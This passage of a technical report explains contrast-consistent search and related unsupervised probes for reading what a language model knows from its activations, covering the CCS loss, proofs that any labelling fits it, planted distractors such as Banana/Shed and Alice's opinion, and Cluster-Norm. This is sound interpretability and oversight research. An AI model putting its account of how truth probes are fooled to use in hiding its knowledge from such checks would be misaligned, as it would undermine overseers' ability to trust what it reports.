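# Extra constraints for finding what a language model knows without labels

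## Why consistency under negation does not single out knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding out what a language model knows by inspecting the numbers it computes internally. It needs neither the model's own answers nor examples labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based it on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few things inside a model other than its knowledge to obey this rule, so a search for something that does had a fair chance of finding that knowledge.

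Many things besides what a model knows can be consistent under negation, including the opinion of a character in the prompt and the presence of an irrelevant word. Researchers have therefore proposed further constraints, for example that verdicts also respect "and" and "or", that only one of several rival answers is judged true, or that a verdict stays the same when the statement is reworded. What these constraints add depends on how the original test works and where it fails.

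Latent knowledge, the object of the search, is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output reports it. People disagree about whether a language model can know or believe anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) leave this dispute aside in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the most thorough critique of CCS. For them, it is enough that something in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, and that people would like access to it.

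### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list is a vector, a point in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the activations, often along a single direction in that space. A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations. It is usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

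The usual way to train a probe for truth is to collect statements, have people label them true or false, and adjust the weights until the probe reproduces the labels. This works well where good labels exist, but people may not know the answers. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings can produce errors the raters miss. A probe trained on labels from the same people would learn the same errors. According to a talk on the DeepMind critique, also called *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, labels are missing where the risk is highest: as systems grow stronger, people can still measure how well they perform but find it harder to learn why, and have no labels for the reasons.

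Labels have a second problem even when they are correct. They record what people know, or what people suppose the model knows, and Farquhar and colleagues stress that nobody has a ground truth for what the model itself knows. A probe trained on human labels might find the model's representation of human opinion instead of its knowledge. The two agree wherever people are right, but they differ in the cases where a probe would be useful.

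CCS avoids the need for labels by using pairs of texts. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher runs the model on "Are cats mammals? Yes" and on "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations at the last token of each. The two texts form a contrast pair. Any two answers work if exactly one is right, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. If we call the first text x⁺ and the second x⁻, answering the question amounts to deciding which of the two is true.

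### The CCS loss

The halves of a pair differ in two obvious ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, so a normalisation step comes first, to remove the other one. It averages the activations of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtracts that mean from each of them, then does the same for the texts that end in "No":

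φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(x) stands for the activations and μ for the mean. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which matters less. After the subtraction, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts no longer form two separate clusters.

A linear probe then maps each half to a probability of being true, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where θ holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for its two outputs on a pair. Training looks for the θ and b that make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

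consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss for the pair is 0.05.

Each term is meant to rule out a trivial way of minimizing the other. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent but has a confidence loss of 0.25 on every pair. A probe that answers 0 to everything has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1 because it calls both halves of each pair false.

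Because training only approximates consistency, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two slightly different estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the cats this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the question falls on the upper side of 0.5.

CCS does not determine whether the upper side means "true" or "false", because a probe that reverses every classification is just as consistent. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and kept the better one, so a reported CCS accuracy on a test set cannot fall below 50%. They also sketch a way to choose between the readings without labels, using the fact that joining two statements with opposite truth values by "and" always produces a false statement.

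The confidence term is also asymmetric, because a probability near 0 makes it small but a probability near 1 does not. If a probe had to output one constant k for every text, the loss would be (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4 and is not symmetric about one half. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This lowers the confidence loss on the cat question from 0.04 to 0.01.

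Burns and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with their outputs adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and a linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Two other results also suggested to them that the direction CCS found concerned truth. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it had not just learned which label was common in one of them. And when they put a string of absurd answers before the question, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon, the accuracy of asking UnifiedQA directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

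Neither result is strong evidence that the direction represents what the model knows. The absurd prefix hardly affected most of the other models, and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd one, so the drop may come from the prompt's odd format. The same direction works on many tasks, but people already know the answers to these tasks, so a feature for "what most people would say" would transfer just as well as a feature for what the model knows.

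CCS did less well in later measurements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports accuracies of 67% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (judgements about chatbot replies), even with the best layer and the better of the direction's two orientations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 30 of 100 CCS runs scored below 90% on generic yes-no questions, and the directions CCS found were no more stable than others as a conversation went on.

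### How much work the consistency term does

Two simpler methods start from the same contrast pairs. CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by top principal component) subtracts the normalised activations of one half of each pair from those of the other, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and sorts the questions into two groups by the sign of their differences along that direction. K-means divides the same differences into two clusters, each around its own centre.

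Neither method has a term that makes probabilities add up to one. Yet CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% in the comparison where CCS averaged 71.2%. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the closeness with a line of algebra. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

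Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, where a probe gives confident probabilities. The last term adds to the total when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which is consistency under negation. So a direction along which the differences vary a lot will tend to have a low CCS loss too. A feature's salience usually means how much of the variation in the activations it accounts for. On this analysis, CCS and CRC-TPC both favour whichever contrasting feature is most salient.

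In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b. They picked five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87% and 100%. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. Using other means to stop the consistency-only probe from answering 0.5 to everything did not restore its accuracy. They argue that consistency means little along a direction where nothing varies, since all the probabilities there are near 0.5 anyway. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions of high variance, which often include the wanted feature when the contrast pairs are well made.

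This is a problem for the original argument, because the logically motivated consistency term contributes less than the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues added to rule out a degenerate solution. Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing CCS with CRC-TPC. The two methods give the same answer to individual questions more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. This suggests that something other than the consistency term leads them to the same answers, although agreement alone would not count against CCS, because two methods that both read the model's knowledge would also share its mistakes.

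### Two theorems

Could the loss single out knowledge even in principle? Farquhar and colleagues proved that it cannot.

**Theorem 1.** For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and, after averaging, returns exactly h.

The rule can be anything at all, for instance whether the question contains the letter "k". The proof consists of writing the probe down and substituting it into the loss. Set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) for every question q. Then:

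- consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0
- confidence loss = min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because h(q) is 0 or 1 and so one of the two numbers is 0
- averaged verdict = ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

"Are cats mammals?" contains no "k", so the probe for that letter assigns probability 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No". Its loss is zero even though it assigns all the probability to the wrong answer.

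A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the squeezing function only approaches those values. The second theorem allows outputs between 0 and 1. It uses the exclusive or, written XOR or ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For numbers between 0 and 1, it is defined as a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

**Theorem 2.** Let p be any probe, and let its classifier f(q) be 1 if p̃(q) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Let g be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Then the probe p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)] has the same symmetric CCS loss as p, and its classifier is g.

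In plain terms, go through the questions and leave alone those on which p already agrees with g. On the rest, replace each of the two probabilities by one minus itself. For the cats, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss was 0.01 and is now (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss is 0.01 before and after. The averaged verdict has moved from 0.85 to 0.15, and the answer has flipped at no cost. (Under the original confidence term the same change would lower the loss from 0.04 to 0.01, which is why the theorem needs the corrected one.)

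A low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found knowledge, because for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

The theorems concern which probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems leave open whether the probe used in practice, a weighted sum of activations, can express a given rule, and whether training would find that rule if it can. When a dataset has fewer texts than activations per text, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the texts it trains on. For a rule to hold on new questions too, the model must encode something suitable along a direction in its activations. The outcome of training depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and nobody has a robust argument that any of these favours knowledge.

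CCS's inventors expected that few features in a real language model would satisfy its loss, but they never said that the loss had only one solution. The theorems do not address that expectation.

### Banana and Shed

To test it, Farquhar and colleagues planted rival features in the prompts and checked which features the probes detected. They used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (also used in the original CCS experiments), and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions). For each setting, they trained every method from 50 random starting points, or seeds, and compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one.

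The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. In the ordinary version, each review appears in a pair of prompts, one ending with the statement that its sentiment is positive and the other ending with the statement that it is negative. The modified version adds a word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both prompts in a pair get the same word, which is unrelated to the review.

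With the ordinary prompt, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well on Chinchilla. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. CRC-TPC and k-means sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the word with 100% accuracy. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The activations still contained the sentiment grouping, but it was less prominent.

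The effect varies with the setting. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, Chinchilla showed a similar pattern, but its accuracy was lower to begin with. On DBpedia, where the task is to name the topic of a text, the examples still grouped more prominently by the right answer than by the distracting word, and CRC-TPC and k-means kept finding the answer, while CCS sometimes found the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the word, though some of its CCS probes still learned it. Laurito and colleagues repeated the IMDb version on Mistral-7B and confirmed the main result, with accuracies of 53% for CCS and 51% for CRC-TPC, against 94% for a probe trained with labels.

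The failure also occurs in data where nobody has planted a distracting word like "Banana". One example is COPA, a dataset of everyday cause and effect in which the model must choose the more plausible of two continuations. CCS does little better than chance on it. Schouten and Bloem used a variant of CCS that ranks all directions by how strongly the halves of the pairs contrast along them. The top direction tracked whether the chosen continuation was pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it separated guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, so the model did encode something close to the answer, but pleasantness was more salient.

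### How a distractor survives normalisation

The Banana/Shed result is puzzling because it is not clear how training could produce a probe that simply detects "Shed". Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so such a probe would give both halves the same probability. If it gave each half a probability of 1, the consistency loss would be 1, the worst possible value.

The probe has learned a different feature, "the text ends in Shed" XOR "the appended answer is negative". For a review followed by "Shed", this is true of the positive half of the pair and false of the negative half, and for a review followed by "Banana" it is the other way round. The two values are therefore opposite within every pair, as consistency requires, and the averaged verdict is 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana". This is the probe of Theorem 1, with the word as h.

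Normalisation does not remove this feature, as we can see in a small model with three coordinates. The first coordinate is +1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative". The second is +1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". The third is the product of the first two and represents the XOR.

| Text ends in | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | (+1, +1, +1) | (0, +1, +1) |
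| negative. Shed | (−1, +1, −1) | (0, +1, −1) |
| positive. Banana | (+1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, −1, +1) | (0, −1, +1) |

The mean of the positive texts is (+1, 0, 0) and that of the negative texts is (−1, 0, 0). Subtracting each mean from its own group of texts sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the third unchanged, because the product is +1 for half the texts in each group and −1 for the other half. Subtracting the negative half of each pair from the positive half then gives (0, 0, +2) for every "Shed" pair and (0, 0, −2) for every "Banana" pair. The word by itself cancels out, leaving only its combination with the answer. CRC-TPC and k-means work on these differences, so they fail along with CCS. Laurito and colleagues derive the same remaining term for a general pair of features.

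Truth has the same form. Whether the positive half is true depends on the review, so the truth of a text is a combination of the review's sentiment and the appended answer. In the differences, truth appears as a coordinate that is +2 or −2, scaled by how strongly the model encodes it. If the word's coordinate has a larger scale, the method finds the word instead of truth. A stricter normalisation that removed every combination with the appended answer would also remove truth.

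All this assumes that the model represents the combination along its own direction, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If a model encodes two features along two directions, a linear probe can read their AND and OR from those directions alone. Reading their XOR requires a third dimension, because in two dimensions the four possible cases sit at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

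In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of every pair of features in the study with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks had thought it absurd that models would represent such XORs and ran the experiments to refute the idea. The texts were statements about which country a city is in, some containing "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". The probes could read even the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which a language model has no evident use for. Another test copied the normalisation of CCS by subtracting separate means from the statements with and without "not". A linear probe could then no longer detect the "not", but it could still read the XOR.

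The XOR directions in this study were much less salient than those of the basic features, which may explain why ordinary probes trained with labels seldom go wrong in this way. CCS has less protection because normalisation and pairing remove the more salient basic features. The result may also be weaker elsewhere. A commenter who tried a similar test on another model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features, reached over 90% on each feature alone and at most 75% on their XOR. It remains unclear why models encode such combinations. One suggestion is that having both features and their XOR lets later layers read any logical function of the two.

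### Alice's opinion, stated and implied

The second planted feature was an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues opened the IMDb prompt by introducing Alice, an expert at judging film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added her opinion, choosing at random whether she called it positive or negative. They then asked for the model's own view and ended the prompt with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

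On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the actual sentiment poorly. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. A single mention of her view was enough for the methods to predict it on Chinchilla and T5-11B. On T5-FLAN-XXL the view had to be stated more insistently, and the main experiments on that model repeated it five times in different words.

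Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may not have found what Alice believes. The word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice in the prompt, once as Alice's view and once as the appended answer, and a probe that only checks whether the two words match would give identical results. The words match in exactly one prompt of each pair, and the probe's averaged prediction is Alice's opinion. This would repeat the Banana and Shed result with more natural words. The Alice experiment shows that CCS can miss the sentiment, but not whether it found a representation of somebody's belief instead.

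The effect was weaker on Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues found that adding Alice's opinion lowered CCS's accuracy on sentiment to 56%, compared with 85% for a probe trained with labels, but only a few of the CCS probes detected her opinion. Probes on the other models they tested did so more often, though less than the original figures would suggest.

The third experiment removes the matching words. It uses DBpedia, where the model chooses between two topics for a short text. Alice never states a view on the text in question, so her view has to be inferred from her earlier answers. The prompt opens with three worked examples. In the ordinary version, Alice answers all of them correctly. In the modified version, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company", so she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about one, and the prompt includes this reason. A fourth text follows, with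 Alice's choice filled in as "1" in one half of the pair and "2" in the other.

Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half, where Alice's answers are correct, to decide which end of each direction meant "true". This prevented a probe that followed Alice from having its wrong answers flipped and counted as correct. CCS did well on the other topics, but on companies nearly half of its probes gave Alice's wrong answer.

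Of the three results, this one comes closest to a probe detecting a character's belief, but it is also the least secure. CRC-TPC and k-means kept giving the correct answer on the same activations. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high with either prompt, and on T5-11B the probes seemed mostly to detect whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on Mistral-7B, where no CCS probe matched Alice's view on companies. They suspect that the model, a tenth the size of Chinchilla, represents her attitude too weakly. Their control figures also give some support to CCS, because Mistral-7B's direct answers did match Alice's view, with accuracy on companies falling from 96% to 39%, while most of the probes still gave the correct topic, as CCS was meant to do. Even on Chinchilla, the probes that matched Alice's view may have learned a cruder rule that reverses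 the correct choice whenever the topic is a company and does not depend on any representation of Alice.

These experiments point to two kinds of false candidate. A distractor feature tracks something unrelated to truth, such as the presence of "Shed" or the pleasantness of a continuation. A persona feature tracks what some character or group believes, as the model represents it. There is solid evidence from several models for distractor features, but only thin evidence that CCS has ever found a persona feature. The Alice experiments are not the only reason to worry about persona features, since Farquhar and colleagues also saw accuracy change when the prompt merely described a careful professor, and they expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many different people. They think better consistency checks could rule out distractors as crude as Banana and Shed. A character's beliefs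 are harder to rule out, because a sensible character is consistent too. Each further constraint on the search should therefore be judged on whether it excludes distractor features and whether it excludes persona features.

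## Removing distractors by normalising within clusters

Ordinary normalisation does not remove the combination of extra word and appended answer, because the combination averages zero across texts with the same answer. Its average is not zero across the texts that also end in "Shed", so sorting the reviews by their extra word and normalising each group separately would remove it.

With a real dataset, nobody knows which distractors to sort by, so Laurito and colleagues leave the sorting to a clustering algorithm. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has four steps:

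1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two halves, ½[φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)].
2. Sort these averages into clusters. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for places where many points lie close together. It works out the number of clusters by itself, and they require only that each cluster contain at least five pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the positive halves from every positive half and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the negative halves with their own mean and standard deviation.
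4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

Cluster-Norm adds no condition to the CCS loss. It only changes the activations on which the probe trains.

### A worked example

Take four film reviews: a good one and a bad one followed by "Shed", and a good one and a bad one followed by "Banana". Suppose the model encodes three things about each text. The first coordinate is the word, +5 for "Shed" and −5 for "Banana". The second is the combination of word and answer, which is +3 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and −3 otherwise. The third is truth, +1 if the appended answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The model therefore encodes the combination three times as strongly as truth. (A coordinate for the answer alone would vanish under either normalisation, and the example skips the division by the standard deviation.)

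The second and third coordinates change sign when the answer changes, so they cancel when we average the two halves of a pair. Only the word remains, and the averages fall into two clusters.

| Review | Average of the pair | Difference, ordinary normalisation | Difference, cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, "Shed" | (+5, 0, 0) | (0, +6, +2) | (0, 0, +2) |
| Bad, "Shed" | (+5, 0, 0) | (0, +6, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
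| Good, "Banana" | (−5, 0, 0) | (0, −6, +2) | (0, 0, +2) |
| Bad, "Banana" | (−5, 0, 0) | (0, −6, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |

After ordinary normalisation, the differences have a variance of 36 along the second coordinate and 4 along the third, so CRC-TPC picks the second and sorts the reviews by their extra word. If we normalise within clusters instead, both positive halves in the "Shed" cluster have +3 on the second coordinate, so subtracting their mean leaves zero. The same happens to the other halves and in the other cluster. The differences then vary only with truth, so CRC-TPC finds it.

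### What protects the truth feature

Normalising does not remove truth in the example because each cluster contains one good and one bad review. Among the positive halves of the "Shed" cluster, one is true and one is false, so their mean on the third coordinate is zero and subtracting it leaves that coordinate unchanged.

Laurito and colleagues cluster the average of each pair's two halves to keep the algorithm from sorting by truth. One half of every pair is true and the other false, so the average doesn't depend on which half is true. This precaution is sensible but doesn't cover every case, because both halves also contain the same review, and a property like "this review is favourable" survives the averaging just as the word does. If the model encoded that property so strongly that the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, every positive half in the cluster of good reviews would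 be true. Their mean on the third coordinate would be +1, and Cluster-Norm would erase truth by subtracting it. The combination of word and answer would survive because it averages zero in each cluster.

A partly imbalanced cluster loses some of the truth signal. If "positive" is the right answer for a share q of the pairs in a cluster, the variance along the truth direction shrinks to 4q(1 − q) of its value in a balanced cluster, which is 36% at q = 0.9. Small clusters can be uneven by chance. If both answers are equally common, one in sixteen clusters of five pairs will have the same right answer throughout, and those clusters lose the truth signal entirely.

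Laurito and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes the average of a pair carries no information about knowledge. They say this assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study. Their main experiments were favourable to it because they assigned the distractors at random, so each right answer appears about equally often in clusters that follow the distractor.

Truth and the distractor are both properties of the question combined with the appended answer, so Cluster-Norm removes whichever combination involves a property that splits the averages into groups, without using a definition of truth.

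The property that splits the averages depends on how large the activations are along each direction. Burns and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in CRC-TPC. A network could stretch one direction in its activations and shrink it back in the next layer without behaving any differently, so its behaviour doesn't determine the variance along that direction. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN with straight-line distance, which the same stretching also changes.

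### The combination that remains

The general derivation has one more term than the example. For a review followed by word j, Laurito and colleagues write the difference between the halves, before any normalisation, as a sum of four parts:

difference = A + Dⱼ ± T ± Tⱼ

A is the effect of the appended answer, Dⱼ is the answer combined with word j, T is truth, and Tⱼ is truth combined with word j. The signs depend on which answer is right. If both answers are right equally often, the last two terms average zero. Ordinary normalisation then subtracts A + ½(D₁ + D₂) and leaves

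±½(D₁ − D₂) ± T ± Tⱼ

In the example D₁ is +6 and D₂ is −6, which gives the ±6 in the table. Normalising within cluster j subtracts A + Dⱼ instead, and leaves

±T ± Tⱼ

Laurito and colleagues keep Tⱼ because it relates to knowledge, but it can still mislead a probe. In the simplest case, Tⱼ equals truth after "Shed" and the opposite of truth after "Banana". A probe that followed Tⱼ would classify every "Shed" review correctly and every "Banana" review incorrectly, for an accuracy of 50%. If the model encoded this combination more strongly than truth, a probe could learn it even after perfect clustering.

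A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives a reason to expect such terms. A model that computes many features with the same components will compute each of them slightly differently depending on which others are present. It would then represent truth slightly differently after "Shed" than after "Banana", even though it has no use for the difference. The results on long conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* are consistent with this explanation. CCS probes that worked on generic factual questions in an empty context often did worse than chance on them later in a conversation, which means their answers were reversed. A probe that had picked up truth combined with context would also reverse its answers when the context changed.

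### Results with random words and a stated opinion

In the random-word experiment, Laurito and colleagues drew pairs of words from a corpus and appended one word from each pair to half of the film reviews and the other to the rest. In the second experiment, they inserted Alice's randomly chosen verdict on each review. For each setting, they trained 50 probes on Mistral-7B activations from three quarters of the way through the network and measured how well the probes identified the sentiment of new reviews.

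| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The result with random words matches the derivation. Before cluster normalisation, the direction of greatest variance separated the reviews by their extra word, and afterwards it separated them by sentiment. The remaining gap to the probe trained with labels is 13 points for CRC-TPC and 17 for CCS.

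Part of the gap may come from the way Laurito and colleagues tested the probes. They applied Cluster-Norm only to the training texts and normalised the test texts in the ordinary way, because they wanted the probe to work on new data, which may not fit any of the training clusters. The distractor is therefore still present at test time, and the probe has to be insensitive to it. In the worked example, the second coordinate is zero in all the training texts, so if a probe happened to start with a large weight on it, neither term of the CCS loss would reduce that weight. On a test text, the weight would then let the distractor affect the probe's output. CRC-TPC has no random starting weights, which could explain why it gained more.

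When asked directly, without any extra word, Mistral-7B identified the sentiment of 86% of the reviews. Both repaired methods did worse than this when an extra word was present. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the model's direct answers were right only 59% of the time, while CCS with Cluster-Norm was right 77% of the time. So in the second experiment the probe recovered information that the model's answers did not show.

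The second experiment is harder to explain. Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement in CCS to removing Alice's opinion, but few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B had tracked her opinion, and most were no better than chance at sentiment. Removing her opinion can directly fix only the probes that tracked it. The others must have been tracking something else, which Cluster-Norm may also have removed. Across the models they tested, Cluster-Norm also tended to help a little on prompts that did not mention Alice's opinion, which again suggests that it removes more than her opinion. CRC-TPC, which had already kept more of the sentiment, gained one point.

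Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B, at four depths in each network. With random words, Cluster-Norm usually helped. With Alice's opinion, it helped less, and on Phi-2 it made the probes worse. They suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but their figures for direct questions do not support this well. Phi-2 identified the sentiment of 84% of the plain reviews, whereas Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B managed only 51%, and Cluster-Norm did not make the probes worse on either of those. Direct questions are a rough measure of ability, since a model can fail them because of the format, but the Phi-2 result remains unexplained.

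### Opinions that follow a rule

The experiment with Alice's implied opinion about companies could not show whether Cluster-Norm helps, because the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B were mostly unaffected by her opinion and CRC-TPC classified every company correctly.

The derivation suggests that Cluster-Norm would not have removed Alice's implied verdict anyway. Her verdict is the correct choice, reversed whenever the text is about a company. It therefore combines truth with a property of the question, as Tⱼ does, and Cluster-Norm keeps terms of that form. Clustering the texts by topic would not help, because Alice picks each choice about equally often within the company cluster, so her verdict averages about zero there and normalising does not remove it.

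The same holds for any character who is right about most things and consistently wrong about some subject. The opinions that Alice stated outright were a much easier target, because they were random and appeared as one of two words in both halves of the pair. Cluster-Norm's success with them shows that it can remove a repeated word with a name attached, but not that it can remove persona features. Laurito and colleagues state in their abstract that the method does not distinguish latent knowledge from the knowledge of a simulated agent, and when they varied the prompt to test this, Cluster-Norm made almost no difference.

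### A professor's answer to a maths problem

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried the method on a more natural distractor. Each prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a maths problem from GSM8K, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The claim was labelled true in one half of each contrast pair and false in the other. Before the solutions, the prompt included a professor's numerical answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

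Canavan and colleagues found that the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most of the methods they tested by more than ten percentage points, so there was a loss for Cluster-Norm to repair. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalisation for either CCS or the method this report calls CRC-TPC. They did not run Cluster-Norm on their full set of datasets.

The reason for the failure is not known, but most likely the professor's choice did not form clusters. Unlike "shed", which is the same word at the end of every text that contains it, the professor's number differs between problems, and the model has to compare it with two solutions to work out which one it supports. The averages of the pairs may vary much more with the subject of the problem or the length of the solutions than with the professor's choice. If the professor supports the first solution in half of each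 cluster's problems and the second in the other half, the distractor averages zero within the cluster and normalising does not remove it. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, Cluster-Norm is the same as normalising over the whole dataset. Checking whether the clusters line up with the professor's choice would test this explanation.

It is also possible that the clustering removed the strongest distractor and the probe then found the next strongest instead of truth. Judging a worked solution without writing out any reasoning is hard for a model of this size, so it may encode correctness only faintly. A third possibility is that the model uses the professor's opinion as evidence, as an unsure reader reasonably might, and shifts its own estimate of which solution is correct towards the professor's. Removing the professor's influence would then also remove part of the feature that the probe is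 supposed to find.

The professor's remark is closer than a random word to what a real dataset might contain, though a single test on one model does not show that Cluster-Norm generally fails on natural text. The large gains on Mistral-7B came from distractors that repeat one of two fixed wordings throughout the data. These are the easiest distractors for a clustering algorithm to find and for a person to notice and delete.

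### Other ways of separating features

Later work has mostly approached the same problem differently. Schouten and Bloem contrast their ranking of directions with Cluster-Norm because the ranking keeps the less relevant directions instead of eliminating them. It gives each direction a number. On the Amazon reviews, the first number is much higher than the rest, a sign that the pairs isolate one feature. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the numbers decline gradually, and CCS results vary from run to run. A researcher can use the ranking to detect that several features are competing, which Cluster-Norm does not show, but still has to decide which of them is truth.

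*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares the options within each question, so it doesn't need clusters. Its method reads which option of a multiple-choice question a model recognises as correct. The main version learns from questions that the model answered correctly when it was honest. A version without labels subtracts the average of a question's options from each option's activations and takes the direction of greatest variance, which is similar to the main version's direction. The subtraction removes anything that all the options share, such as the subject of the question, so no algorithm has to find it. The paper says this addresses Farquhar and colleagues' worry that unsupervised methods follow whatever is most salient, but it does so only for features that the options share. With two options, the subtraction is equivalent to taking the difference between them, as CRC-TPC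 already does, and it would not remove a mark on only one of them, such as a professor's endorsement.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) removes truth directions instead of distractors, and uses labels to do it. It trains a probe on several kinds of true and false statements together, deletes the direction the probe finds from the activations, and repeats this until little is left that works across all of them. Probes trained on the remainder are still accurate for their own kind of statement but fall towards chance on the others. In the notation used above, a direction that gives the truth in domain j and nothing elsewhere is an equal mixture of T and Tⱼ. Models therefore seem to encode truth in combination with other properties of the text, and Cluster-Norm leaves those combinations in place.

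## Requiring coherence across "not", "and", "or" and "if"

Another approach is to make the CCS test harder to pass, rather than changing the activations as Cluster-Norm does. Truth satisfies many rules besides the one about negation, and a feature like "the text ends in Shed" need not satisfy them. In early 2023, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues proposed adding such rules to the CCS loss, starting with rules for "and", in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*.

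### Rules for "and" and "or"

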